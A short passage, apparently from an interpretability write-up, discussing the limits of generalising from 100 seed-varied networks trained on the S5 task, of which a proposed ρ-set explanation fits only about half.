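We also can't infer from this case how often explanations of large models are wrong. These networks learned one artificial task, and a model that learns many tasks at once might have more rival explanations or fewer. But the 100 networks trained on S5 differed only in their random starting weights, and the ρ-set account still fits only about half of them. Researchers usually have only one copy of a large model, so they can't check whether a copy trained from another seed would need a different explanation.
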